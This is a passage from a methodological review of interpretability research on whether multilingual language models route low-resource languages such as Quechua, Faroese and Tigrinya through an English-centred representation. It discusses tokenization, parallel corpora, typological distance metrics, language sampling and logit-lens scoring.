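The problem is worse for scripts that are rare in the training sample. The Tigrinya word for "before", ቅድም, has three characters, each of which takes up three bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. If a tokenizer has no tokens for these characters, it splits the word into nine single-byte tokens. The first byte is the same for all standard characters of the Ge'ez script, in which Tigrinya is written, and of the Khmer and Burmese scripts, so its probability doesn't identify the word or even the script. Researchers can score all of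 a word's tokens instead of only the first, but this requires further assumptions.

In some languages, the answer can be more than one word, so a larger tokenizer vocabulary would not make it a single token. In the English–Tigrinya lexicon from *LLM Probe* (Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl, 2026), about a third of the distinct Tigrinya entries have more than one word (2,000 of 6,073), compared with about a seventh of the English ones (967 of 7,068).

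Fragmentation may also change how a model handles a language. Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's early layers join the pieces of a word before the model processes its meaning. If so, a heavily fragmented language may reach the shared space at a later layer, and a researcher who compares all languages at the same layer could wrongly conclude that the language never reaches it.

They also suspected that a lack of single tokens strengthens the detour through English, but Estonian, which has almost none, behaved much like Chinese on the repetition task. The task may matter more, since Bayazit and colleagues point out that a model can copy a word from the prompt without retrieving its meaning.

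These single-token shares apply only to Llama-2's vocabulary. Many newer models have much larger vocabularies, so researchers need to count tokens per word again for each model and language. Counting requires only a word list and the tokenizer, and researchers should publish the counts with their results.

### The supply of parallel text

Tests that compare whole sentences avoid the need for one-token answers, but they require parallel sentences. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, chose parallel text for their alignment score because it exists for more languages than ordinary benchmarks do. Four collections cover most of the languages that a test might need:

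| Collection | Coverage | Text |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, now continued as FLORES+ | 204 combinations of language and script | English sentences from Wikimedia sites, with translations checked by people |
| Belebele | 122 language varieties | Reading questions about FLORES passages |
| NTREX-128 | 128 languages | English news and its translations |
| Parallel Bible, as prepared for *MEXA* | 1,401 combinations of language and script | 103 verses in each |

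The table makes the choice of datasets look wider than it is. Belebele reuses passages from FLORES, so a result found on both is not independently confirmed. Beyond about 200 languages, little text is available except religious text. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) drew on the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish in more than 1,000 languages. The library offers recent prose as well as the Bible, but its subject matter is still narrow, and the study could use only 18 of the languages.

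Bible translations can make hidden states look more or less similar for reasons unrelated to an English-centred space. English versions are all over the web, so a model has probably memorised many verses, and for some small languages a Bible translation may be much of the text it has seen. Names such as Jerusalem and Moses also look alike in many languages. A verse and its translation could therefore have similar hidden states because the model recognises the passage, even if it would not understand a new sentence in the language. Many translations use old-fashioned wording, or spelling that the community has since changed, which would lower the similarity. Comparing Bible and FLORES results for languages that appear in both would show how large these effects are.

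FLORES may have leaked into training data too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier checks that flagged FLORES in all seven models examined. The paper's own check, which compares a model's performance on original and paraphrased items, flagged only 1.2% of model-language combinations. The results are compatible because a model can have seen a sentence without performing measurably better on it.

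The low figure is less reassuring for rare languages because the check relies on another language model to write the paraphrases, and poor paraphrases make contamination harder to detect. If the model being tested for a hub saw an English sentence next to its translation during training, the similarity of their hidden states may partly reflect that pairing.

Even the competence check has too few test items in some languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses a grammar benchmark covering 101 languages, with 2,298 items for German, 112 for Amharic, 40 for Abkhazian and 28 for Apurinã, an Indigenous language of Brazil. In each item, the model should prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. A model that got 20 of the 28 Apurinã items right would score 71%, but the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 85%,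 which barely excludes guessing. Languages with more text on the web do not always have more items, as Bengali has 21 and the much rarer Gheg Albanian has 677.

### How translation from English favours English

Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 242 datasets covering 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset separately, they found that 56% of the data was translated from English, 36% originated in the language itself, and the rest was partly adapted. The share of original data was about 20% for the least-resourced languages and 40% for the best-resourced. Test data is therefore translated from English most often in the languages where the hypothesis most needs testing.

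Test sentences translated from English can favour the hypothesis because translators tend to keep the source's word order, idioms and topics. A Swahili sentence translated from English is therefore likely to resemble English more than one that a Swahili speaker wrote unprompted. A model may then give the translated sentence a more English-like hidden state, even if it treats ordinary Swahili differently.

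The other effect would appear even if the model treated all languages alike. Suppose that an English sentence has a meaning represented by the point e, and that each translator lands slightly off it, at tᵢ = e + dᵢ. If the errors dᵢ are independent, average out to zero and have a mean squared length of σ², then

E|tᵢ − e|² = σ²,  E|tᵢ − tⱼ|² = 2σ²

If translation errors are independent, the average squared distance between two translations is twice that between a translation and the English original. English then appears at the centre just because every translation started there. Real errors are not fully independent, since translators into related languages face similar choices, and good translators keep their errors small. But the effect looks like the predicted result, so finding that English is the nearest language in FLORES is weaker evidence for an English-centred space than it seems.

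The most direct remedy is to translate in the other direction, from sentences that speakers wrote in the tested language into English and the other candidate languages. The same bias would then favour the tested language, so if English still came out as the centre, the direction of translation could not explain it. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original datasets in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, so suitable sentences exist for some African languages, but they still need to be translated to create parallel data.

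### Machine translation and the shortage of speakers

Word lists depend on English in the same way. In the Llama-2 study, DeepL translated both the words and the cloze sentences from English, and Wendler and colleagues discarded words that it translated differently alone and in the cloze sentence. This filter catches inconsistent translations, but not a mistake that DeepL makes both times or a sentence that no speaker would write. For Estonian, they suggested that human experts and a list of synonyms might have raised the success rate, so part of the failure on the cloze task may be due to the test.

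The Tigrinya lexicon illustrates the work a better list requires. Teklehaymanot and colleagues scanned a printed dictionary, corrected the errors by hand and added entries from native-speaking linguists, which gave them 7,234 phrase pairs. Two linguists then independently labelled a sample of 500 pairs and agreed on 91% to 96% of the labels, depending on the category.

Such checks affect the results. The lexicon has two Tigrinya words for "applauder", one masculine and one feminine, and several for "attentive" and "that". A test that accepted only one word for each meaning would understate the probability of the Tigrinya answer at every layer and so make English look stronger.

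Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only eight of 51 benchmarks described their annotators' backgrounds, and that researchers themselves created most of the datasets. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether a speaker of the language saw the test.

### Language labels, training data and analysis tools

Some methods need software to identify a text's language. For their tests on ordinary sentences, Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from the middle layers and passed them to GlotLID, a classifier built with low-resource languages in mind. Text decoded from a middle layer is often fragmentary, and short fragments are hard to identify when languages share words and spelling. If the classifier mistakes Galician for Portuguese, a model that stays in Galician will appear to use a related language as its hub.

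Researchers also need to know how much text in each language a model was trained on, and developers often do not disclose this. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Developers disclosed the languages of the training data for 60% of the 15 models with downloadable parameters and for none of the eight closed models.

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, found a way to estimate the missing figures. They had each model generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and identified the language of each one, on the assumption that models write languages roughly in proportion to their training data. For Llama-2, whose developers published the true shares, the estimated ranking of languages had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the real one. The method gives the following percentages:

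| Source | English | Chinese | All languages outside Common Crawl's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen-3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 1.0 |

The estimates are useful for English and Chinese but not for rare languages. For Qwen-3, the last column represents about 1,000 texts across all the remaining languages, so many of them would appear only a few times or never. Researchers also should not take a language's share of the web as its share of the training data. The table shows that the two differ widely even for English, and the gap is probably no smaller for Amharic.

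Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for analysing hidden states, can add a bias of their own. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features in a large but limited set, and researchers then look for features that respond to the same concept in several languages. Because the set is limited, training favours features that help to rebuild many of the hidden states in the training data. If these come mostly from English text, a pattern specific to Quechua may get no feature and be left in the reconstruction error. The analysis would then find only the features that Quechua shares with English, and would suggest a shared space whether or not the model relies on one. Comparing the reconstruction error across languages would reveal this problem.

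### Which obstacles a better method would remove

Most of these obstacles are technical:

| Obstacle | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of several tokens | Score the whole word | The model still reads the language in fragments |
| Parallel text from English | Translate out of the tested language | The cost of translators |
| Unchecked word lists | Pay speakers to write and check them | Few trained linguists for some languages |
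| Unreliable language labels | Use tasks with known answers | Less evidence about free text |
| Undisclosed training data | Use models with public corpora, such as OLMo | A small choice of models |
| English-trained autoencoders | Train them on the tested language as well | Little text to train them on |

Better measurement cannot make up for a model's poor knowledge of a language, because it cannot find a meaning that the model never extracted. But this obstacle is shrinking for some languages. Takase and Honda gave several models school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Llama-3.1-8B solved 79% in English, 55% in Swahili and 53% in Telugu, while Gemma-3-27B solved 96%, 84% and 83%. Memorised problems may inflate these scores, since Uppadhyay and colleagues found signs of contamination for the same benchmark in 45.5% of the model-language pairs they checked. Arithmetic problems also need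 only a limited vocabulary. Even so, a lack of ability no longer seems a good reason to leave out Swahili or Telugu.

Part of the problem is that these studies used small models. Bayazit and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as did Trinley and colleagues, approximately, and the Estonian test used the smallest Llama-2. Small models take less compute to analyse, but they tend to perform worst in low-resource languages. Repeating the tests on larger open models would bring more languages above the competence threshold without requiring a new method.

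Even a larger model may not handle languages such as Apurinã and Abkhazian well enough for the test. Training on more text would help, but it would also reduce the scarcity whose effect the test is meant to measure. A model can sometimes learn a language from little text because it has already learned a close relative, as it might learn Galician through Portuguese, but such a language is not typologically distant from everything the model has learned well. The languages that matter most to the hypothesis are therefore the hardest to find, because they must be scarce in the training data and structurally unlike the major languages, yet the model must handle them well enough for a negative result to count.

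## Choosing languages and models so that the causes can be told apart

Suppose a model passes the competence check in Yoruba and shows no English-centred hub. The reason could be scarce training text, but it could also be that Yoruba has no known common ancestor with English, that many tokenizers split off the accents it uses to mark tone, or that the training data contains little about the region where it is spoken. Low-resource languages usually differ from English in several of these ways at once, so the possible causes are confounded. Because a researcher can't change Yoruba's grammar or history, the choice of languages has to take the place of experimental control, which requires a separate measure for each factor.

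### Measuring how much text a model has seen

The best measure of a language's resource level is the number of tokens in that language in the model's own training data. Developers seldom publish this number, so researchers usually substitute the size of a public web corpus. A common choice is MADLAD-400, which Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) built from Common Crawl pages collected up to August 2022. They sorted the pages by language with an automatic classifier, inspected 20 documents per language and kept 419 of 498 languages.

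The sizes depend heavily on cleaning. Before the final filtering, Luxembourgish had 58.4 billion characters and Faroese 0.92 billion, a ratio of 63 to 1. Afterwards they had 576 million and 315 million, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Mislabelled text is a likely reason. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of sentence pairs labelled English–Luxembourgish in CCMatrix, a collection mined from the web, and found that 99% of the supposed Luxembourgish was in another language.

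Even clean character counts are only roughly comparable across languages. A Japanese character usually carries more information than a Latin letter, so the counts understate the amount of Japanese data. The kind of text also matters, and *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) lists it among the factors to control when comparing languages. The MADLAD-400 audit found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages. The corpus label must also match the language variety in the test material. MADLAD-400 has 12.4 million characters under "Quechua", but only 368,000 under Ayacucho Quechua, the variety in FLORES-200.

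### Measuring typological distance

Linguists have recorded the structure of thousands of languages in databases. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) covers features such as word order and whether a language inflects with prefixes or suffixes. Grambank codes 195 grammatical features for 2,467 language varieties. URIEL merges WALS and other databases into lists of ones and zeros for 4,005 languages, and its companion tool, lang2vec, provides precomputed distances between any two of them.

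These ready-made distances are least reliable for the languages that matter most here. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, found that URIEL had no typological information at all for 31% of its languages. They could reproduce most of its distances by assuming that it replaces a missing value with 0, or an entirely empty list with all 1s, and then computes

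d(u, v) = (2/π) · arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

where u and v are the two languages' feature lists. Two languages without any data therefore come out as identical, while patchy data has the opposite effect. Take two languages that share four features, so that both should have the list (1, 1, 1, 1). If linguists have documented only two of these features in the second language, its list becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). The cosine falls to 0.71 and the distance rises from 0 to 0.5. For comparison, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, give lang2vec distances of 0.22 between Danish and Norwegian and 0.59 between Danish and Spanish. Languages with little text also tend to have few published grammars, so part of any correlation between scarce data and typological distance may come from the database itself.

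URIEL gives Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly the same language, a syntactic distance of 0.71. In the revised version, *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024), the distance is 0.00. *URIEL+* adds Grambank and four other sources, and by default it gives no distance between languages with no recorded features in common. However, 87% of its values are still missing. Users can fill them in with software estimates, but if the estimates come from the most similar documented languages, which are often relatives, the resulting distance partly measures ancestry.

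A safer method compares only what linguists have recorded for both languages. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, do this with Grambank:

dist(a, b) = √( (D/|S|) · Σ (a_f − b_f)² ), summed over the features f in S

Here S is the set of features recorded for both languages, and D is the total number of features (209 after splitting those with several possible values). The formula correctly puts the two languages in the example at distance 0. The estimate is rough when S is small, so researchers should report the size of S. The formula also gives every feature equal weight, although there is no evidence that they all matter equally to a language model.

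Language family is a poor substitute for any of these distances. For 32% of the languages in Grambank, the most similar language belongs to a different family. Common ancestry can affect a model only through what related languages share in their text, such as grammar, vocabulary and spelling.

### Measuring script and tokenization

The share of a language's tokens that also occur in English text is more informative than whether the language uses the Latin script. It shows differences of degree and reflects both a shared alphabet and shared words.

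Tokens per word, the usual measure of fragmentation, works poorly across very different languages. One word of Kalaallisut, the Inuit language of Greenland, can correspond to a whole English sentence, and Japanese is written without spaces between words. A better measure is the number of tokens in a set of parallel sentences divided by the number in the English versions.

### Why a diverse sample is not enough

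Researchers often try to address these differences by testing "typologically diverse" languages. Ploeger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that made this claim in the title or abstract and found no common definition. Many papers gave no justification, and others supported the claim by counting language families. The samples differed widely in average syntactic distance. One consisted of English, French and Spanish, and another of North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh. No language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers.

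A skewed sample of languages can change a study's result. In XTREME-R, a popular multilingual benchmark, most languages inflect mainly with suffixes and none mainly with prefixes. On its task of finding a sentence's translation, XLM-R averaged 77.3 over all languages but 64.9 when each type of inflection had equal weight.

*A Principled Framework* proposes choosing languages by measured distance, for one of two aims. A variety sample contains languages that are as different as possible, to catch exceptions. A probability sample contains languages that are as independent as possible, to avoid bias towards any group. Both help to show how far a finding extends, but neither separates its causes, since even an extremely diverse sample could lack a language that is distant from English and has plenty of text. To separate the effect of distance from that of the amount of text, a study needs languages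 that depart from the usual pattern, in which more distant languages have less text.

### A grid of real languages

Such languages exist. In the table below, low-resource means fewer than one billion characters in the cleaned MADLAD-400.

| Language | Characters | Family | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-resourced, close to English** | | | |
| Danish | 83 billion | Indo-European (Germanic) | Latin |
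| Icelandic | 6.4 billion | Indo-European (Germanic) | Latin |
| **Low-resource, close to English** | | | |
| Luxembourgish | 576 million | Indo-European (Germanic) | Latin |
| Faroese | 315 million | Indo-European (Germanic) | Latin |
| **Well-resourced, distant** | | | |
| Turkish | 199 billion | Turkic | Latin |
| Japanese | 132 billion | Japonic | Kanji and kana |
| Finnish | 101 billion | Uralic | Latin |
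| Korean | 44 billion | Koreanic | Hangul |
| **Low-resource, distant** | | | |
| Kalaallisut | 279 million | Eskimo–Aleut | Latin |
| Yoruba | 239 million | Atlantic-Congo | Latin |
| Quechua | 12 million | Quechuan | Latin |
| Inuktitut | 8 million | Eskimo–Aleut | Syllabics |

A language can be distant from English in ancestry, in structure, or in both. Yoruba and Quechua are both unrelated to English, but Yoruba has the same basic word order as English and little inflection, while Quechua puts the verb last and builds long words from suffixes. If a model worked through an English-centred space for Yoruba but not for Quechua, structure would be a better explanation than ancestry, provided the model knew both languages well enough.

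Four of these languages make an unusually clean test. Danish and Finnish have similar amounts of text, as do Faroese and Kalaallisut. All four use the Latin script and come from the Nordic countries or Greenland. Let H be any measure of the hub, such as the share of words for which English is the nearest language. Then

effect of data = ½ [ (H_Danish − H_Faroese) + (H_Finnish − H_Kalaallisut) ]

effect of distance = ½ [ (H_Danish − H_Finnish) + (H_Faroese − H_Kalaallisut) ]

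Comparing the two differences in the first line also shows whether data scarcity and linguistic distance interact, which a correlation with data size alone cannot show. If H falls only slightly from Danish to Faroese but sharply from Finnish to Kalaallisut, scarcity matters mainly for distant languages.

Kalaallisut words are longer than Finnish ones and will probably break into more tokens, so structure and tokenization still vary together. FLORES-200 does not include Kalaallisut, so the test needs new translations. Many models may also fail the competence check in Kalaallisut.

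Other pairs isolate a factor less completely but are useful as further tests:

| Comparison | Factor that varies | Roughly constant | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic and Faroese | Data (20 to 1) | Grammar, family, script | Help from related languages |
| Turkish and Quechua | Data (16,000 to 1) | Verb-final order, suffixes, script | Family, region, Spanish loanwords |
| Faroese and Kalaallisut | Family and structure | Data, script, contact with Danish | Tokenization |
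| Turkish and Korean | Script | Verb-final order, suffixes, ample data | Family, vocabulary |
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script and tokenization | Language and meaning | Data in each script |

Comparing the same language in two scripts gives the tightest control over grammar. Software can convert Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin letters almost without error, so a researcher can give a model the same sentences in both. If only the Latin version reaches the shared space, grammar cannot be the reason. But changing the script also changes the tokens, so this comparison cannot show whether the script or the tokenization matters. Inuktitut, which is written in both syllabics and Latin letters, allows the same test in a low-resource language. The comparison is weaker for a language that people seldom write in the second script, because the model may never have been trained on such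 text.

Luxembourgish is close to German and has borrowed heavily from French, and Philippy and colleagues report that models often confuse it with German. The candidate centres must therefore include German and French. Philippy and colleagues also treat Luxembourgish as close to a best case for a low-resource language, so finding an English hub in Luxembourgish would be weak evidence of one in Quechua.

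### Thirty languages and a correlation of −0.95

The largest study of how data affects hidden states shows what happens without such a grid. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, compared 30 languages in nine models: three each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They passed FLORES sentences through each model, drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens per language at every layer, and averaged the cosine similarity of their hidden states. A high average means that the states crowd into a narrow range of directions, which makes tokens harder to tell apart. They then correlated this average with the language's size in MADLAD-400, using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rank orders. For the largest model in each family, the correlations were:

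| Depth in the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| 25% | −0.93 | −0.73 | 0.38 |
| Middle | −0.93 | −0.89 | −0.71 |
| 75% | −0.90 | −0.89 | −0.81 |
| Final layer | −0.95 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

In Llama, the less text a language has, the closer together its hidden states are. This relationship is weaker in Gemma's final layer and reversed in its early layers.

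These languages do not separate the effect of data from the effects of other factors. The 13 with the most text are 12 European languages and Turkish. The other 17 are all African, and 16 of them are not Indo-European. If every African language had more crowded states than every language in the other group, for whatever reason, and the amount of text made no difference within either group, the expected correlation between text and crowding would still be about −0.74, give or take 0.1.

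Beyond the input, the correlations for Llama 3.1 8B are clearly stronger than the divide between the groups alone would produce, so the divide cannot fully explain them. The same is true of Qwen3 8B in the middle and at 75% depth. The correlations at the input, and several of the final-layer ones for Qwen and Gemma, are no stronger than the divide would produce. Even within the groups, languages with more text tend to be closer to English. The five languages with the most text are all Indo-European, and the African language with the most is Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch.

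Amharic was an outlier because its hidden states did not fit its data size and their pattern across the layers was unlike that of similarly resourced languages. Meyer and Buys attribute this to the Ge'ez script, since Amharic shares no tokens with the other 29 languages, all of which use Latin letters. Their explanation is plausible because Hausa, which belongs to the same family and has a similar amount of text, was not an outlier. But Hausa and Amharic also differ in word order and word formation, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. Tigrinya, which uses the same script as Amharic, and Oromo, a Latin-script language of the same family and region, would make a better test. Both put the verb last, as Amharic does, and have little text.

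The paper claims only that data availability is a strong and consistent factor, not that it is the main one, and reports that the finding still holds when only the Latin-script languages are included. That check excludes only Amharic, so it controls for script but not for language family or region.

A second experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the amount of training data. The researchers trained each model further on text in one of ten African languages, which adds training text without changing the language's grammar, script or tokens. Averaged over the ten languages, similarity in the final layer changed by between −0.105 and +0.054 depending on the model, and it rose in two of the Gemma models. This gives only weak support to the idea that more text spreads the states out, though one pass through a modest corpus may be too little to undo the original training.

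The average compares Yoruba tokens with each other, so it does not measure their closeness to English. Yoruba states could crowd together near the English ones or far from them. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts the English-hub hypothesis. But it does give a reason for caution when testing the hypothesis, because crowding raises the similarity of unrelated sentences as well as translations.

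### Related languages are not independent evidence

The usual significance tests treat every language as an independent observation. But Zulu and Xhosa are alike mostly because they descend from the same language, and neighbouring languages borrow from one another. Linguists call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

Jäger (2025), in *Computational Typology*, shows how badly it can mislead. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 and a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.44. Jäger then split each language's values into parts:

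x_i = μ + (family effect) + (language effect)

and estimated one correlation for the family effects and another for the language effects. Between families the correlation was 0.58, but within them it was −0.07. A further model used a family tree of languages, so that Spanish counts as closer to Portuguese than to Greek. It found no clear link between changes in the two quantities along the branches (−0.04, interval −0.10 to 0.02). Jäger concludes that population size does not directly cause larger sound inventories and that geography and history probably explain the pattern. Such controls do not make every correlation disappear. The tendency of languages with prefixes to use prepositions also held along the branches of the tree.

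The 30 languages in the hidden-state study come from only five families, and 24 of them belong to just two, Indo-European and Atlantic-Congo. For clusters of equal size m, a standard approximation of the number of independent observations is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between members of a cluster. With 30 languages in five families of six and an assumed ρ of 0.6, n_eff is 7.5. About eight independent observations can establish a correlation at the 5% level only if it is stronger than about 0.7, whereas 30 would need only 0.36. Testing more sentences doesn't help, because it makes the estimate for each language more precise but adds no languages.

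Matched pairs use a small number of languages better. Each pair consists of two close relatives, one with much more text than the other, so most of what they inherited cancels out. If data had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that six independent pairs all go the same way is 2 × (½)⁶, or 3%, while for five pairs it is 6%. Six suitable pairs would be:

- Icelandic and Faroese
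- Hindi and Bhojpuri
- Turkish and Turkmen
- Indonesian and Minangkabau
- Amharic and Tigrinya
- Zulu and Swati

They come from five families, all 12 languages are in FLORES-200, and the better-resourced member has between 11 and 15,000 times as much text.

This design probably understates the effect of scarcity. A model may handle Faroese well because it was trained on so much Icelandic and Danish, whereas Quechua has no relative with comparable amounts of text. The comparison of Turkish with Quechua is still necessary because the pairs only show how scarcity affects a language with a better-resourced relative.

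### Models with public training data

The nine models in the hidden-state study provide closer to three independent tests than nine, because models from the same family largely share their training data and design. The developers have not disclosed what the models were trained on, so the study had to rely on MADLAD-400 instead.

Apertus and OLMo are models whose developers publish the training data or the means to rebuild it, so a researcher can count the text in each language and search for test sentences that the model has already seen. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is trained mostly on English, while Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions, covers more than a thousand languages. The counts still depend on software that identifies languages, so for the rarest languages a speaker should check a sample of the text.

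Both projects also release checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. The grammar, script and tokenization of Faroese stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, while the amount of Faroese the model has been trained on grows. Comparing checkpoints therefore separates the effect of data from the effects of the language's fixed properties, without training a new model. But the model has also been trained on more of every other language by each later checkpoint, so a closer match to English might reflect general improvement. Comparing Faroese with Icelandic at the same checkpoints would help to separate the effect of more Faroese data from that improvement.

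Apertus is the better choice for the main test, because OLMo was trained on too little text in most of the grid's languages to pass a competence check. OLMo is more useful as a contrast, because its training data favours English so heavily. If both models pass the check in Danish and Finnish but only OLMo shows an English centre, the training mixture is a more likely cause than the structure of either language, although the models also differ in design. Tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma can then show whether a result holds more widely, but not how much text is needed to produce it, because their training data is unavailable.

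## Reading the middle layers through the model's vocabulary

The logit lens is the easiest way to look inside a model, and most claims that models pass through English depend on it. It needs only a list of words, with no training or parallel sentences. But it can show only tokens from the model's vocabulary, and for a language like Quechua those are mostly fragments of words.

### Running the lens on a low-resource language

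The procedure adapts the word tests of Wendler and colleagues to languages whose words take several tokens:

1. Collect 100 to 200 everyday words with speakers of the language, who list every answer they would accept, including loanwords. Do the same for English and the other candidate languages.
2. Write translation prompts with four or five worked examples, in which English is neither the input nor the output. Turkish to Quechua would do.
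3. Remove words that share a first token with their translation in English or another candidate language.
4. At each layer, apply the lens to the last token of the prompt. For each language, add up the probabilities of all tokens that can begin an accepted answer.
5. Score the complete answers too, because a short opening token can begin many words.
6. Repeat step 4 with English words that have nothing to do with the answer, as a control.
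7. Average over the words and plot each language's score by layer, with correct and incorrect answers on separate plots.

The word lists need equal care in every language. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, took theirs from Google Translate, which gave an average of 7.5 accepted answers per word in English, 1.4 in Yoruba and one in Amharic and Telugu. English therefore had more chances to match.

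Step 3 has to cover more than English. The Quechua word "libru" (book) comes from the Spanish "libro", so its first token may count for both languages. Some overlap remains after this step, because "f" and "fl" can begin both "fleur" and "flower". Dropping every token that can begin an answer in two candidate languages removes this overlap. Bayazit and colleagues did not exclude words merely for sharing a first token with English, so the same probability can appear in two of their curves. Shared scripts also make it hard to assign tokens to one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* could not distinguish Japanese tokens from Chinese ones and compared only English with non-English, which would hide a hub in a third language.

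The control in step 6 is needed because the middle layers can favour English whatever the word is. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, the total probability of Latin-script tokens in translation from English to Nynorsk rises from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.94 at layer 19. When the target is Russian, Cyrillic stays at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reaches 0.38 only at layer 24. So if the answer means "school", the English word "school" should also score well above "river" and "bread". Otherwise the lens output shows a general preference for English rather than the answer's meaning.

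The plots should show the summed probabilities themselves. Some measures, such as the fraction of prompts for which English leads, require converting these sums into shares that add up to 100%. If English has a probability of 0.004 and Quechua 0.001, English gets a share of 80%, although the lens gives almost no probability to either language.

### A worked example

Suppose the answer is "school", which is "escuela" in Spanish and "yachay wasi" (house of learning) in Quechua. The tokenizer has one token for the English word, two for the Spanish and five for the Quechua. The product in the table is the whole-word score that Zhong and colleagues used. **All numbers in this example are invented.**

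| Answer | Lens probability of each token at layer 20 | All opening tokens | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| school | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| esc-uela | 0.10, 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| y-ach-ay-was-i | 0.05, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.038 | 0.52 |

The column for all opening tokens includes other ways to begin each answer, such as "sch", "es" and "ya". English leads clearly on this measure and on the product. The product penalises long answers, since every extra token multiplies it by a number below one. A common correction is to take the geometric mean, which for Quechua is the fifth root of 0.038. But this puts Quechua ahead of English, because few continuations are possible after "yach", so the later tokens are easy to predict and raise the average.

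The two ways of scoring whole answers therefore have opposite biases, which most affect languages whose words are split into many tokens. The opening tokens are the best main measure, because nothing in the prompt reveals how the answer begins. Researchers should choose the main measure in advance, report the others beside it, and be wary of cut-offs. Trinley and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, but in this example it would keep Spanish and exclude Quechua.

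Bafna and colleagues use another method for words of several tokens. At each step, they add the final layer's most probable token and then read the middle layers' most probable tokens. A middle layer may therefore continue a word that the final layer began in another language. In one Hindi-to-Turkish example, the fifth layer from the end gave "동물lar", the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending. Such mixtures show that the meaning is present, but they make it hard to assign the state to one language.

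### When a language has few tokens of its own

English can come first in this test even if the hidden state favours no language. Suppose the state *h* at layer 20 represents only the idea of a school. A token scores well only if its row in the unembedding matrix points in a similar direction to *h*. Training adjusts the row for "school" in contexts where that word comes next, so the row comes to point towards the idea of a school. It adjusts the row for "y", the first token of the Quechua word, wherever any word beginning with that token comes next, in any language, including the Spanish word "y" (and), so that row has little to do with schools. The English token therefore scores higher because English has a token for the idea and Quechua does not. The Quechua token can only rise later, when the model prepares to spell the word out, and the plot will look the same as if the model had worked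 through English.

Tokenization cannot be the whole explanation for Llama-2, because English also came first when the model translated into Chinese and every Chinese answer was a single token. To test this explanation for Quechua, a researcher can compare English with other languages that have a single token for the answer, such as Spanish or Chinese for suitable words. If English still leads, a shortage of Quechua tokens cannot explain its lead over those languages. The researcher can also include English answers that the tokenizer splits. If the English lead disappears for those words, tokenization is the likelier cause.

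### Solving the task and translating the answer

Bafna and colleagues cover more low-resource languages than most studies that use the lens. They gave Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B 400 words to translate from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, a total of 108 combinations, including a few that pair a language with itself. Neither model officially supports Telugu or about ten of the other languages, including Amharic, Yoruba, Swahili, Marathi and Nepali.

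Their hypothesis is that a model first finds the right concept and then translates it into the target language, and that the translation step causes many of the failures in low-resource languages. They count a word as solved if any layer before the last produces a correct translation in any language except the source. The share of failures due to translation is then

(words solved before the last layer − words correct at the end) / words wrong at the end

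If a model solves 320 of 400 words but gets only 160 right at the end, translation accounts for 160 of the 240 failures, or 67%. The averages over all target languages were:

| Source language | Aya-23: failures due to translation | Llama-3.1: failures due to translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

For low-resource target languages such as Nepali and Cebuano, the models often had the right concept in an earlier layer but seldom produced the right word. The share of such cases reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1. With Telugu, Aya-23's main difficulty was understanding the source word. It reached the right concept for only 25.3% of Telugu words on average, compared with 84.6% of Spanish words. These results support checking reading and writing competence separately.

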